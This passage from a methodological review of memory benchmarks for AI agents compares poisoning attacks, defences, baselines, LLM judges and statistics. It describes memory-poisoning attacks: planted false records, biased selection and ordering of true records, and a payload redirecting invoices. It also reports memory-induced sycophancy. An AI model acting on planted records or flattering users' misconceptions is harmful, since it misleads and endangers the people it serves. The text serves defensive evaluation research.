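|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 35.2 | 49.0 | 68.8 | 33.5 |
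| Qwen3.8-Flash | 52.6 | 61.9 | 67.7 | 42.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.8 | 65.0 | 57.3 | 37.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 67.3 | 70.7 | 79.0 | 56.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 71.7 | 79.4 | 63.9 | 50.8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 84.0 | 87.1 | 69.4 | 60.7 |

Coverage is between 92% and 98% for multiple choice but much lower for free-form answers, so the free-form scores for different models are computed on noticeably different sets of questions. Attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Flash have a higher success rate than attacks on Qwen3.8-Flash but succeed on a smaller share of all questions. The order of GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.6-Luna also reverses between the two measures.

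The last column counts every excluded question as a failed attack, so it doesn't provide the true ranking either. If the attacks had succeeded on all the excluded questions, the shares would be about 80% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74% for Qwen3.8-Flash. The results are compatible with either model being more vulnerable.

Differences in which questions are eligible can reverse a ranking of models. Suppose a test has 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones. For Model A, only the easy questions are eligible, and the attack changes 10 of its answers, for a rate of 20%. For Model B, all 100 are eligible, and the attack changes 5 easy answers and 30 hard ones, for a rate of 35%. Model A has the lower rate, but on the easy questions the attack changes twice as many of its answers as Model B's.

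A fairer comparison would use only the questions on which every model is eligible, as *MemForm* does when it compares methods of updating. These shared questions may be few and easy, so a report should also give their number and each model's coverage.

### Why the defences helped so little

*MemForm* tested five defences against all five interventions. The next table gives attack success rates on eligible multiple-choice questions for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in per cent.

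| Defence | Content | Evidence | Scope | Selection | Order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 66.2 | 70.4 | 68.9 | 56.8 | 58.8 |
| Keyword filter | 31.7 | 66.2 | 70.4 | 68.9 | 56.8 | 58.8 |
| Memory sanitisation | 31.7 | 66.2 | 70.4 | 68.9 | 55.2 | 58.5 |
| Judge model on writes | 30.7 | 65.3 | 69.5 | 68.2 | 53.6 | 57.5 |
| Task Shield | 30.3 | 60.7 | 63.8 | 63.6 | 53.0 | 54.3 |
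| A-MemGuard | 31.7 | 63.9 | 66.1 | 69.9 | 21.4 | 50.6 |

The keyword filter searches for commands, such as instructions to ignore earlier rules, and it never triggered because the records contained no such wording. A defence that inspects records one by one can detect little when all the records are true and only their selection or order is harmful.

A-MemGuard, which compares records and sets aside those that don't fit, has the lowest average, but nearly all its advantage comes from one column. On the scope cases, it intervened on 46% of the clean records and 18% of the poisoned ones. A varied, clean history can look less consistent than a one-sided, poisoned one. With Claude Sonnet 5, A-MemGuard cut the attack success rate for order from 37.1% to 14.2% but raised it for invented evidence from 19.1% to 30.7%.

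Defences can also cause errors when memory is clean. *MemForm* measures these errors on questions that the undefended agent answered correctly. A-MemGuard introduced errors on 2.4% of these questions with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 5.2% with Claude Sonnet 5. This measure can't show whether a defence also corrected mistakes, because it excludes the questions that the undefended agent got wrong.

The results are weaker evidence against the original Task Shield and A-MemGuard, because *MemForm* had to adapt both to a different kind of memory. Every defence that needed a language model used GPT-5.4-nano, a small model. A stronger model might detect more false evidence, but it would still need information about which records were missing to detect a biased selection.

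### Severity and repair

An attack success rate gives the same weight to a missing attachment and a payment to a thief. Zou and colleagues measure severity with counterfactual memory regret, the average increase in loss that an attacked memory causes:

$$\text{CMR} = \mathbb{E}[L_{\text{attacked}} - L_{\text{clean}}]$$

Here the loss $L$ is the share of a task's checks that the agent fails. In one task, the agent must email meeting minutes to a client, and the checks cover the recipient, the summary and the attachment. Changing the remembered recipient made the agent fail one of the three checks, so the loss rose from 0 to 1/3. In another experiment, Zou and colleagues used three ways of choosing attacks from a fixed set of memory edits. Random choice gave a success rate of 57.6% and a regret of 0.683. Choosing for success raised the success rate to 75.3% but regret only to 0.696. Choosing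 for regret gave a slightly lower success rate, 71.3%, but a higher regret, 0.783.

Regret can be negative. On AgentDojo tasks with GPT-4o, AgentPoison turned a success into a failure in 2.5% of pairs but lowered the average loss by 0.069, because improvements elsewhere outweighed the harm. How well regret measures harm still depends on the checks. In the example above, sending confidential minutes to a stranger adds one third of a point to the loss, while sending nothing could add a whole point. Zou and colleagues repeated their main comparison with double weight on payments, irreversible actions and the use of external tools, and their severity-guided attack still had the highest regret.

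Repair must be tested separately, after the harm has begun. *MemForm* describes MemSecBench, a 2026 benchmark that follows an attack through writing, execution and forgetting. The test should compare success on later tasks before and after the clean-up, and count the legitimate records lost in the process. It should also search for propagated records. In Yang and colleagues' tests of A-MEM with optimised payloads, 63% of the recorded retrievals included a propagated record, so deleting only the original malicious records at the end of a trajectory could leave much of the payload in place.

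In tests with GPT-4o, Zou and colleagues found that MemAudit, which examines a memory store for poisoned records after the fact, lowered the average regret of their own attack from 0.479 to 0.261, leaving more than half of it in place. Cleaning the store also cannot reverse a payment the agent has already made, so a repair score should record completed harmful actions separately.

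## Baselines, history length and choice of model

An agent's score depends on its memory system, but also on the answering model, the embedding model used for search, the length of the history and the wording of the prompt. Baselines help a tester work out how much of the score comes from the memory system. Each baseline replaces that system with something simpler and keeps everything else the same.

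| Baseline | What the answering model receives | What it means if the baseline scores as well as the memory system |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | The question alone | The model knew the answer already or could guess it |
| Random retrieval | Random passages from the history | Any text from the history helps, relevant or not |
| Full context | The whole history | The history fits in the context window, so the test doesn't need a memory system |
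| Verbatim retrieval | Unaltered passages that a search finds for the question | Extracting, rewriting and linking records added nothing |

A memory system that is only as accurate as full context can still be worth using if it leaves the model much less text to process. The tester should then claim lower cost rather than higher accuracy.

### Changing one part at a time

In *MemDelta*, Wang (2026) ran all four baselines on the 500 questions of LongMemEval, using the version with about 50 sessions and 115,000 tokens per history. For verbatim retrieval, Wang cut each history into passages of about 512 tokens and gave the model the ten closest to the question. In another condition, the model kept its own notes and revised them after every session. GPT-4o-mini answered the questions.

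| What the model received | Questions | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No history | 500 | 2.2 |
| Random passages | 500 | 3.2 |
| Its own notes, up to 4,096 tokens | 100 | 42.0 |
| Verbatim retrieval, MiniLM embeddings | 500 | 47.2 |
| The whole history | 500 | 49.8 |
| Verbatim retrieval, OpenAI embeddings | 500 | 53.4 |

The first two rows confirm that the questions require relevant evidence from the history. Full context isn't a true upper limit, because a model can overlook evidence in a long text. Wang calls it a diagnostic ceiling because the search can't miss anything, but verbatim retrieval with OpenAI embeddings scored slightly higher. Neither form of retrieval differed from full context by more than chance could explain.

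The model's own notes scored 42%, five points below retrieval with MiniLM, but the 42% covers only the first 100 questions. On those questions, the gap is at least 11 points. Seventy of them ask about something the user said in a single session, and MiniLM retrieval answered 53 of those 70 correctly, so it scored at least 53% on the 100 even if it missed the other 30.

The two retrieval rows differ only in the embedding model, and switching from MiniLM to OpenAI's model raised accuracy by 6.2 points. When asked how long the user's commute was, the system with MiniLM found a passage that mentioned an hour each way, while the system with OpenAI's model found the right one, which gave 45 minutes. Accuracy rose by more than ten points on three of the six question types but fell by five and ten points on two others.

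A gain of this size can determine whether a memory system appears to work. Mem0 took about two hours to process each history, so Wang ran it on only 100 questions. Wang excluded twelve failed runs, which may slightly favour Mem0. On the other 88 questions, Mem0 scored 72.7%, while verbatim retrieval scored 61.4% with MiniLM and 73.9% with OpenAI embeddings. Mem0's design therefore seems to add 11 points when the baseline uses MiniLM, but Mem0 answered one fewer question correctly than the OpenAI baseline (64 versus 65).

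The near-tie does not prove that the two methods are equally good, because with so few questions Mem0 could be as much as 11 points worse or 8 points better. The two systems also used different OpenAI embedding models, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate Mem0's design. None of the 88 questions are about changed facts or the order of events, where Mem0's updating might help most.

Storing one history cost at least $0.50 with Mem0 and about $0.01 with verbatim retrieval. LongMemEval has only one question per history. An assistant that answered hundreds of questions from the same store would spread the storage cost over all of them, so the difference per answer would be much smaller.

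The choice of answering model had an even larger effect. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with MiniLM embeddings for retrieval.

| Answering model | Questions | Verbatim retrieval | Full context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 500 | 47.2 | 49.8 |
| Claude Sonnet | 300 | 44.7 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 56.0 | 70.0 |

Full context did better than retrieval with Gemini but worse with Sonnet, so the conclusion from testing only one of them would depend on which was chosen. The difference in how many questions the models answered doesn't explain the reversal. On 88 of the 100 questions that Gemini answered, GPT-4o-mini scored 61.4% with retrieval and 60.2% with full context.

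Sonnet's low score came mostly from refusals. Given the whole history, it refused 188 of the 300 questions, for example by replying that it had no information about a playlist that the history names. When Wang cut the history to about 47,000 tokens, Sonnet scored 38% on 100 questions, compared with 61% with retrieval. Cutting a history can also remove the answer, so some of the remaining refusals may have been correct. Newer models may handle long histories better, which is another reason not to assume that a ranking found with one model holds for another.

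*MemSyco-Bench* reports a similar reversal. Qwen3-8B had higher average accuracy with A-MEM than with the full dialogue. GPT-4o mini scored 32.1% with the best memory system, below the 38.8% it scored with the full dialogue.

Some findings hold up when the baseline or the model changes. *Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on shopping, travel and other tasks that depend on what they learned in earlier sessions. A reviewer for the machine-learning conference ICML asked whether keyword search had made the retrieval baseline too weak. The team replied that they had also tested retrieval with embeddings, which did better but still trailed models with the full history. When another reviewer asked whether the results depended on the single answering model, the team added runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which showed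 the same trends.

Wang recommends six practices for evaluating memory systems:

- Include a verbatim retrieval baseline and name its embedding model.
- Include random retrieval.
- Test at least two families of answering model and report whether the ranking stays the same.
- Name every embedding model and report how much the result changes with a different one.
- Report what it costs to write the memory, in model calls, time and money.
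- If a system is too expensive to run on every question, compare all systems on the questions it did answer.

### When the history grows

Spencer tested whether the ranking of memory systems changes as a history gets longer, using the 108 dated questions about the six long-history users and running each set three times. The curated map is a document that a language model keeps within a fixed length by deleting less important entries. The graph links people, things and events, and has no length limit. The layered system combines a graph with a short summary document. Similarity search retrieves the closest records from a store that also has no limit. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

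| System | Week 3 | Week 6 | Week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated map | 81.2 | 79.6 | 78.4 |
| Graph | 75.9 | 79.0 | 90.4 |
| Layered system | 80.2 | 85.8 | 93.2 |
| Similarity search | 75.3 | 68.8 | 74.7 |
| Full history | 82.4 | 85.8 | 88.9 |
| No memory | 16.0 | 16.4 | 16.7 |

A test that ended at week 3 would have ranked the map above the graph, but by week 9 the graph was 12 points ahead. A second judge model's marks showed the same reversal.

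Spencer attributes the reversal to eviction, the deletion of old content to keep the map within its limit. On questions about the earliest part of the history, the map's accuracy fell from 96.3% to 72.2%, while the graph's rose from 94.4% to 100%. Given the full history, the model answered 160 of 162 such questions correctly across the three dates, so age alone didn't make the facts hard to recall. Similarity search deleted nothing, but its accuracy still fell from 88.9% to 70.4% because newer records on similar subjects crowded out the old ones.

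Eviction explains only part of the reversal. Out of 324 answers at each date, the map went from 17 more correct than the graph to 39 fewer, a swing of 56. Questions about the earliest content account for 16 of those 56. On the remaining questions, the map gained 4 correct answers and the graph gained 44. The full-history baseline gained 21 correct answers overall, which suggests that the week-9 questions were easier for a system that had kept everything.

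The point at which the graph overtakes the map also depends on the map's size. The full histories were at most about 5,200 tokens long, and the map gave the answering model about 1,180 tokens per question at every date. The map would start evicting content later if it were larger, and sooner if the user were busier. Testers should therefore report both the length of the history in tokens and the system's memory limit.

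Full context was a strong baseline throughout. On Spencer's other set of users, who have shorter histories, it scored 97.9%, compared with 96.8% for the layered system, the best of the memory systems. At week 9, the layered system led under the main judge but not under the second, while reading about half as many tokens as the full history. A baseline that read only the most recent events, using about as many tokens as the layered system, scored 73.0% on the shorter histories, so recent text alone can't explain the layered system's result.

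Spencer relates these findings to ConvoMem, a 2025 benchmark by Pakhomov, Nijkamp and Xiong, in which full context beat retrieval from memory below about 150 conversations. That threshold doesn't apply directly to other tests, because the length of the conversations and the choice of model also matter. LongMemEval histories have only about 50 sessions, yet Wang found no clear advantage for full context with GPT-4o-mini and a large disadvantage with Sonnet.

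### Does writing or retrieval matter more?

History length also bears on a dispute over whether memory systems succeed or fail mainly in writing records or in retrieving them. Spencer cites two studies from 2026 that suggest retrieval matters more. In SmartSearch, by Derehag and colleagues, a fixed procedure for ranking passages beat stores that a language model had organised. Yuan and colleagues found that accuracy varied by about 20 points between retrieval methods but by only 3 to 8 points between ways of writing records. Wang's comparison also supports this view, since Mem0's resource-intensive writing brought no gain over unaltered passages on the 88 questions.

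Spencer argues that these studies used histories too short to show the importance of writing to memory. The evidence includes the link described earlier between badly stored facts and wrong answers. However, better writing alone does not explain the reversal at week 9. In an audit of the shorter histories, the map's two-stage writing process recorded 84.5% of facts correctly, compared with 74.6% for the graph's single step, and made fewer than half as many errors. The graph still overtook the map on the longer histories, where retaining old content mattered more.

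Part of the disagreement may also be about whether eviction counts as writing. It happens when a system updates its store, but it causes later searches to find nothing. Spencer acknowledges that the systems also differ in how they organise records and how many tokens they use. A better experiment would test every combination of writing method and store type, with the same token budget for each, at several history lengths.

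### Mem0 and Zep on LoCoMo

Two companies that sell memory systems have published conflicting results on the same benchmark. In the paper that introduced Mem0, Chhikara and colleagues reported 65.99% for Zep on LoCoMo and about 68% for the best version of Mem0. Zep responded in *Lies, Damn Lies, & Statistics* that Mem0 had configured Zep's product wrongly. It objected to three choices:

- Mem0 gave both speakers in each conversation the role of user, although Zep expects one user and one assistant.
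- It added dates to the text of the messages instead of using the field that Zep provides for them.
- It ran searches one after another instead of in parallel, which made Zep look slower.

Zep reported 75.14% with its own configuration, after correcting a calculation error in the figure it first published. It describes the corrected result as a 10% lead over Mem0, but that is a relative difference, equal to about seven percentage points.

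In Mem0's own results, a full-context baseline scored about 73%, higher than either memory system. Zep took this as evidence that LoCoMo conversations are too short to test memory. The same objection applies to Zep's corrected score, which is only about two points above full context. That lead is also uncertain, because Zep reran only its own product and took the other scores from Mem0's paper. The comparison therefore needs a full-context run and a verbatim retrieval run in the same set-up as Zep's.

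Zep has since reported 80% and then 94.7% on LoCoMo. The latest score is above the 93.6% that Penfield Labs estimated a perfect system would get, given the errors in the answer key. Zep's 94.7% configuration gives the model a median of 5,760 tokens per question, while a simpler one with 2,680 tokens scored 86.5%. The rise from 66% to 95% therefore reflects corrected settings, later product versions and different amounts of context, and no single comparison separates their effects.

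In a fairer test, each company would approve the settings for its own product. An independent tester would then run every system with the same answering model, prompt and token limit, alongside the simple baselines.

### When the prompt helps create the effect

The prompt that presents the memories can produce part of the effect a test is meant to measure. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) at Writer, an enterprise AI company, studied how memory affects sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. Their paper, *Recalling Too Well*, tests the commercial memory systems Mem0, MemOS and Zep.

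In the main experiment, one language model played a user with a mistaken belief, and another played an assistant that politely corrected the user. A memory system stored the conversation, and an answering model then received a multiple-choice question on the subject. The sycophancy rate is the share of questions on which the answering model switched to the user's wrong answer, counting only those it answered correctly with no history.

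On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time with the original chat as earlier turns of the conversation. The rate was 18.1% with Zep, 34.3% with MemOS and 41.2% with Mem0. Writer's headline figure of a 25-fold increase comes from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which went from 1.6% with the chat to 40.2% with Mem0.

The no-history condition also revealed a fault in the test. In an earlier set of results, GPT-5.2 had a sycophancy rate of 4.8% on science questions before it had seen any user's opinion. Most of this seems to come from 19 medical questions on which the option marked wrong was correct. After Bensal and colleagues excluded these questions from the measure, GPT-5.2's rate on science questions with the original chat fell from 4.9% to 1.5%.

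Zep criticised the research in *Sycophancy is a design choice*, focusing mainly on an earlier workshop paper, also called *Recalling Too Well*. That paper reported two to four times as much sycophancy on science questions with memory systems as with chat history. According to Zep, the paper's prompt told the model to answer "based solely on the evidence in the memories". The baseline with the original chat had no such instruction. This instruction makes sense in a test of recall, where the answer is in the store. But if the store contains only the user's misconception, a model that follows the instruction will give the wrong answer.

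Zep applies the same criticism to the later study, but the prompts that Bensal and colleagues print for their science and moral questions don't contain the instruction. The memory prompt lists the records as "available memories" and then asks the question. Even so, the choice of prompt made a difference. Bensal and colleagues showed the model either the extracted records or the original chat, and used either the memory prompt or a minimal one. These are the sycophancy rates on moral questions, in per cent:

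| What the model saw | Memory prompt | Minimal prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted records | 31.2 | 27.7 |
| Original chat | 21.4 | 12.6 |

The sycophancy rate was 18.6 points higher with the extracted records and the memory prompt than with the original chat and the minimal prompt. Changing only the prompt raised the rate by 3.5 to 8.8 points, depending on whether the model saw the chat or the records. Changing only the content raised it by 9.8 to 15.1 points, depending on the prompt. Writer's own summary, *How personalized context quietly degrades AI accuracy* (2026), attributes the effect to the content because sycophancy roughly halved when the chat replaced the records. It did roughly halve with the minimal prompt, but it fell by only about a third with the memory prompt.

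The table's 31.2% equals the average of GPT-5.2's rates with Mem0, MemOS and Zep. With Zep alone, the rate was 18.1%, below the 21.4% for the original chat with the memory prompt. On this comparison, Zep did not increase sycophancy, while Mem0 nearly doubled it. The company Zep has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but Writer's data support it.

Zep attributes Mem0's result to an instruction to extract memories only from the user's messages, which removes the assistant's corrections. The evidence is consistent with this explanation. With Mem0, the rate was almost the same whether the assistant argued against the user or agreed (42.1% and 43.7%), but it fell to 6.9% when the user admitted the mistake.

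Bensal and colleagues then labelled the assistant's messages as the user's so that Mem0 would extract them too, and sycophancy fell from 41% to 20%. This was only an experiment, because the records then attributed the assistant's corrections to the user. A warning in the prompt that memories may contain misconceptions lowered sycophancy to 26.5%, but accuracy on a LoCoMo recall test fell by one point.

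### What these confounds do to robustness scores

A robustness test needs the same baselines, because an attack can fail for reasons unrelated to careful use of memory. Suppose a tester plants a false address and then asks where the user lives. A model that refuses most questions about a long history, as Sonnet did, will rarely give either the false address or the true one. The tester therefore has to report accuracy with clean memory alongside the attack success rate.

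Changing the embedding model can have a similar effect. If the new model ranks the planted record eleventh and the system retrieves ten records, the attack fails even though the answering model is no more resistant to it. The next attacker may word the record so that the new model ranks it in the top ten. A tester who adds a defence and changes the embedding model together may also credit the defence with the attack's failure. Testing the old and new embedding models, each with and without the defence, would separate the two effects.

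A longer history can dilute a planted record among hundreds of others, and a system with limited space may evict it. To tell dilution from resistance, the tester can run a control that replaces the planted record with an honest one of similar length and wording, in the same position. The figures in this example are invented:

| | After 10 sessions | After 100 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Agent follows the planted record | 40% | 10% |
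| Agent uses the matching honest record | 80% | 20% |

After 100 sessions, the attack succeeds a quarter as often, but the agent also uses the honest record a quarter as often. The agent has become more forgetful, and there is no sign that it is better at rejecting attacks. A useful defence would lower the attack success rate in the first row and leave use of the honest record in the second nearly unchanged. In *MemoryDojo*, the attack's success rate on later tasks with Letta fell from 14% to zero when ordinary conversations came before the attack. Planting an honest preference in the same session as the attack would show whether Letta had also stopped using legitimate new information.

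A full-context baseline can help show what makes a memory system resistant to false claims. Spencer planted one false claim for each of the 14 users with shorter histories, then asked a question that might lead the agent to repeat it. The agent never asserted the claim with the graph, which stores other people's statements as claims by a named source. It did so for two of the 14 users with the map and for two with the layered system. The agent also never asserted the claims when it read the full history, which marks received emails as such. This suggests that resistance doesn't require the graph structure. Spencer concludes that it depends on whether the agent can still see who made a statement, though 14 questions are too few to establish this.

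The configuration error that Zep alleged would be more serious in a security test. If the tester gives every speaker the role of user, a memory system that gives the user's claims more weight than other people's would store a stranger's claim as if the user had made it. The system would then look more vulnerable than it is in normal use.

The prompt can make an attack look more or less effective. An instruction to rely only on memory will probably make planted records more effective, while a warning about false memories may make the agent ignore genuine ones too. The clean and poisoned runs therefore need the same prompt, preferably the one the deployed agent uses. A tester who also wants to measure the effect of the wording can apply the design of Bensal and colleagues by running both clean and poisoned memory with the ordinary prompt and again with the altered one.

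## Judges, repeated runs and sample size

Testing clean and poisoned memory under several prompts can produce thousands of answers, and most testers use an LLM judge to mark them. In Spencer's original study, judging took about 15,000 model calls and answering about 12,700. The judge checks whether each answer is correct or does what the attacker wanted. It may also check the memory store for records that contain the payload, even in other words.

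Marking is hardest when an answer mentions something without endorsing it. An agent might reply, "A note says to copy your invoices to another address, but I can't confirm that you asked for this." The attack has failed, but a judge could wrongly count it as a success because the answer repeats the payload. To avoid this, *MemForm* marks free-form answers in stages. A program settles the answers that plainly state one action (22.5% of 21,330 verdicts), a small model settles most of the others, and a stronger model decides the 18.9% that are still unclear. Both models see the two possible actions as A and B, without being told which one the attacker wanted.

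A judge that reads the memory store may miss a payload that the memory system has reworded or split across records, which makes the system look safer than it is. It may also wrongly flag a harmless record, such as a note that the assistant ignored a suspicious email. These false alarms matter most when successful writes are rare. If 2 out of 100 stores hold the payload, and the judge catches both but wrongly flags 5% of the others, it will report about 7. Running the judge on stores from the clean control, which contain no payload, gives its false-alarm rate. Adding known rewordings of the payload to copies of those stores shows how many the judge misses.

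Some records are hard to classify even for a person. One of the false claims that Spencer planted turned into a record of an event, the arrival of a renewal notice for $890. The notice really had arrived, so a judge looking for false statements might accept the record. A memory can also do harm without clearly stating the attacker's aim. In *MemForm*'s tests of invented evidence with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the agent gave the attacker's answer 92% of the time when its memory supported that answer, and 29% of the time when its memory did not appear to support it.

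Zhao and colleagues trace each record to the input it came from and use their own annotations, rather than a model, to decide whether the record is poisoned. This is harder when a memory system rewrites text, because knowing a record's source doesn't establish whether the harmful part survived.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Researchers often check a judge by having another model mark the same answers. The raw rate of agreement can mislead when one verdict is much more common than the other. If two judges each report a payload in 5% of stores, they will agree on 90.5% of stores even if their verdicts are unrelated. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

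$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $P_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each judge returns each verdict. Kappa is 1 for full agreement and 0 for chance agreement. If the two judges above agreed on 95% of stores, kappa would be only 0.47. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), which compares model judges with human annotators, reports an average human kappa of 0.80.

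Zhao and colleagues had GLM-5.2 re-mark 210 answers. It agreed with their main judge on 94% of them (kappa 0.88), and they conclude that their scores are not specific to one judge. *MemForm* had two other models check 336 verdicts. These models agreed with the main evaluator on 95% and 93% of the verdicts (kappa 0.89 and 0.85), and with each other on 96% (kappa 0.93). *MemForm* describes this as evidence of consistency rather than accuracy, because the models may share errors.

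Shared errors can be common. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had three leading models from different companies choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If two judges are each wrong on 8% of answers, with that correlation, both will be wrong on 4.8% of answers, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent, and they will agree on 94%. The agreement that Zhao and colleagues report is therefore compatible with two judges sharing a wrong verdict on about one answer in twenty. The correlation could be higher or lower when judges mark memory answers, which is a different task from choosing between two responses.

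Adding judges helps less than one might expect. If $n$ judges have an average error correlation of $\rho$, they provide about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. For the three leading models this is 1.4, and for ten judges built from smaller open models, Hossain and colleagues calculate 3.5. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the best single judge did better than the whole panel. Only trusted labels can show how accurate a judge is. Spencer checked about 200 verdicts by hand and found three errors, but describes this evidence as anecdotal. A better check would have people mark a random sample from every system without knowing which system produced each answer.

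### When a judge's errors cancel

Testers often accept an imperfect judge because every system faces the same one. Suppose a system answers a share $p$ of questions correctly, and the judge rejects a share $r$ of correct answers and accepts a share $f$ of wrong ones. The measured score is

$$m = p(1-r) + (1-p)f$$

If $r$ and $f$ are the same for two systems, the measured gap between them is the true gap multiplied by $1-r-f$. The errors shrink the gap but don't change which system is ahead, as long as $r+f$ is below 1.

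A judge's errors no longer cancel if they depend on how a system answers. Two agents might each answer 80 out of 100 questions correctly, with one giving vague answers to the remaining 20 and the other giving specific wrong answers. A judge that accepts 60% of the vague answers and 10% of the specific ones would score the agents 92 and 82. This is a realistic worry because the LoCoMo judge is lenient towards vague answers. Judges can also bias comparisons between answering models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), judges inflated the scores of models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same provider, because they accepted mistakes they would have made too. A reliable reference answer should reduce this effect.

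Spencer provides an unusually complete test. Claude Sonnet 5 marked all 8,985 answers from four memory systems and the full-history baseline, and DeepSeek V3.2 then marked them again. The table gives percentage accuracy on the shorter histories.

| System | Sonnet | DeepSeek | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated map | 94.2 | 82.2 | −12.0 |
| Similarity search | 91.0 | 78.8 | −12.2 |
| Graph | 93.2 | 81.2 | −12.0 |
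| Layered system | 96.8 | 84.5 | −12.3 |
| Full history | 97.9 | 93.0 | −4.9 |

The four memory systems all lost about 12 points, so the gaps between them barely changed. Full history lost only 5 points, so its lead over the layered system grew from about 1 point to 8.5. Sonnet may have been too lenient towards answers based on stored records, or DeepSeek too strict. Human marking would be needed to tell which.

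The two judges agreed on 87.9% of the answers. Both accepted most answers, so chance alone would produce 70% agreement, and kappa was 0.60. DeepSeek rejected 1,029 answers that Sonnet had accepted and accepted only 54 that Sonnet had rejected.

Spencer used McNemar's test to check which margins were statistically significant. The test uses only discordant items, which here are those that one system got right and the other got wrong. If neither system is better, each discordant item is equally likely to favour either one. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed, and researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. In each pair of numbers below, the layered system's wins come first.

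| Layered system compared with | Sonnet | DeepSeek | Effect of re-marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph, shorter histories | 37 to 7 (p < 0.0001) | 74 to 47 (p = 0.018) | Lead survives |
| Map, shorter histories | 45 to 23 (p = 0.010) | 88 to 69 (p = 0.15) | Lead is no longer significant |
| Full history, shorter histories | 16 to 25 (p = 0.21) | 28 to 98 (p < 0.00001) | Full history takes a clear lead |
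| Full history, week 9 | 27 to 13 (p = 0.039) | 12 fewer correct (p = 0.18) | Lead reverses, without significance |

The layered system's lead over the map shrank only slightly, from 22 answers to 19. It lost statistical significance because the number of discordant items rose from 68 to 157, and a lead of 19 is much more likely to arise by chance among 157 such items than among 68. The graph still overtook the map as histories grew, and this pattern was clearer under DeepSeek's marks.

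### Fourteen probes and 42 answers

In Spencer's test with one planted false claim for each of 14 users, the agent answered each question three times. With the graph, it asserted none of the claims in 42 answers. To see how much this proves, let $p$ be the agent's failure rate on probes of this kind. The chance of no failures on $n$ independent probes is $(1-p)^n$, and the 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

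$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

With $n = 42$ the bound is 7%, but the 42 answers are not independent. Three answers to the same question about the same email mostly show how the agent handles that email. Counting each probe once gives $n = 14$ and a bound of 19%, the figure that Spencer reports. Even this bound is too low, since the probes share a family of templates. A bound of 7% would require 42 different probes, and a bound below 1% would require 299.

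The repeated runs were still useful, because each of the two claims that got through with the layered system did so in only one of three answers. If each had a one-in-three chance of doing so, a single run would have missed both 44% of the time.

Spencer's data can't establish that the graph is safer than the layered system. Their results differ on only two probes, and if each probe were equally likely to favour either system, both would favour the same one half the time (p = 0.5). Even if every differing probe favoured the graph, a significant difference would require at least six of them.

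Spencer also tested a graded series of six emails: an absurd lottery win, a generic debt, a subscription, an invoice, a message imitating a known contact and an open instruction to change the memory. With the graph, the agent made no false assertions. A flat store, which keeps claims as plain statements, failed on the subscription, the invoice and the imitation, but not on the absurd email or the openly manipulative one. Marking a claim as "unconfirmed" in the store did not stop the agent from asserting it later. The flat store would have scored perfectly on a test with only the two extremes. Each level had just one email, so the pattern needs confirming with several different emails per level. By the same formula, the graph's zero failures out of six are compatible with a failure rate as high as 39%.

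### Sixteen rows against ten

Percentages can make a small test look precise. Zhao and colleagues report results on 47 attacked rows, so the fine-tuned manager's ECA of 34.0% represents 16 rows and A-MemGuard's 21.3% represents 10. If we treat these as results from separate samples, the difference is 12.8 points, with a 95% interval from about −5 to +31.

Both managers faced the same rows, so a paired test could be more informative, but it needs the number of rows on which only one of them succeeded. Zhao and colleagues don't give this for the pair, although the totals limit the possibilities:

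| Only the fine-tuned manager succeeds | Only A-MemGuard succeeds | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 16 | 10 | 0.33 |

The difference is significant only if the fine-tuned manager succeeded on all ten of A-MemGuard's rows. Publishing the result for each row would show whether it did.

Zhao and colleagues do give such counts for the comparison with the untuned manager. On the 47 rows and 50 more from AgentPoison, fine-tuning fixed 21 and broke 3, which is much stronger evidence of an improvement. They also trained the manager three times, and its ECA on the 47 rows averaged 41.8%, so the run in the main comparison was worse than average. The extra runs show how much training varies, but they reuse the same 47 attacks and so don't increase the sample of attacks.

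A study that makes many comparisons also needs a stricter significance threshold. *MemForm* has five defences and five interventions, so about one of the 25 comparisons would have a p-value below 0.05 by chance even if no defence had any effect. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, includes corrections for multiple comparisons.

### Users and trajectories as clusters

Sessions in the same trajectory are not independent, and neither are questions about the same user, because those questions share facts. Treating them as independent makes the results look more certain than they are. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends standard errors that account for such clusters. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was three times the ordinary one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift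 in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing (2026), who found that the standard errors reported in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

A common solution is the cluster bootstrap. The tester draws users at random with replacement, keeps all the questions about each user drawn, recalculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. On Spencer's shorter histories, this gives an interval of 0.2 to 5.5 points for the layered system's 2.7-point lead over the map. For *MemoryDojo*, the tester would draw whole trajectories, each with all its sessions and all four attacker aims.

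The right choice of cluster isn't always obvious. *MemForm* draws whole cases, since one case can have several questions. But its 1,016 cases come from only 235 scenarios, and two cases built from the same scenario may succeed or fail together. Drawing whole scenarios would be safer and probably widen the intervals.

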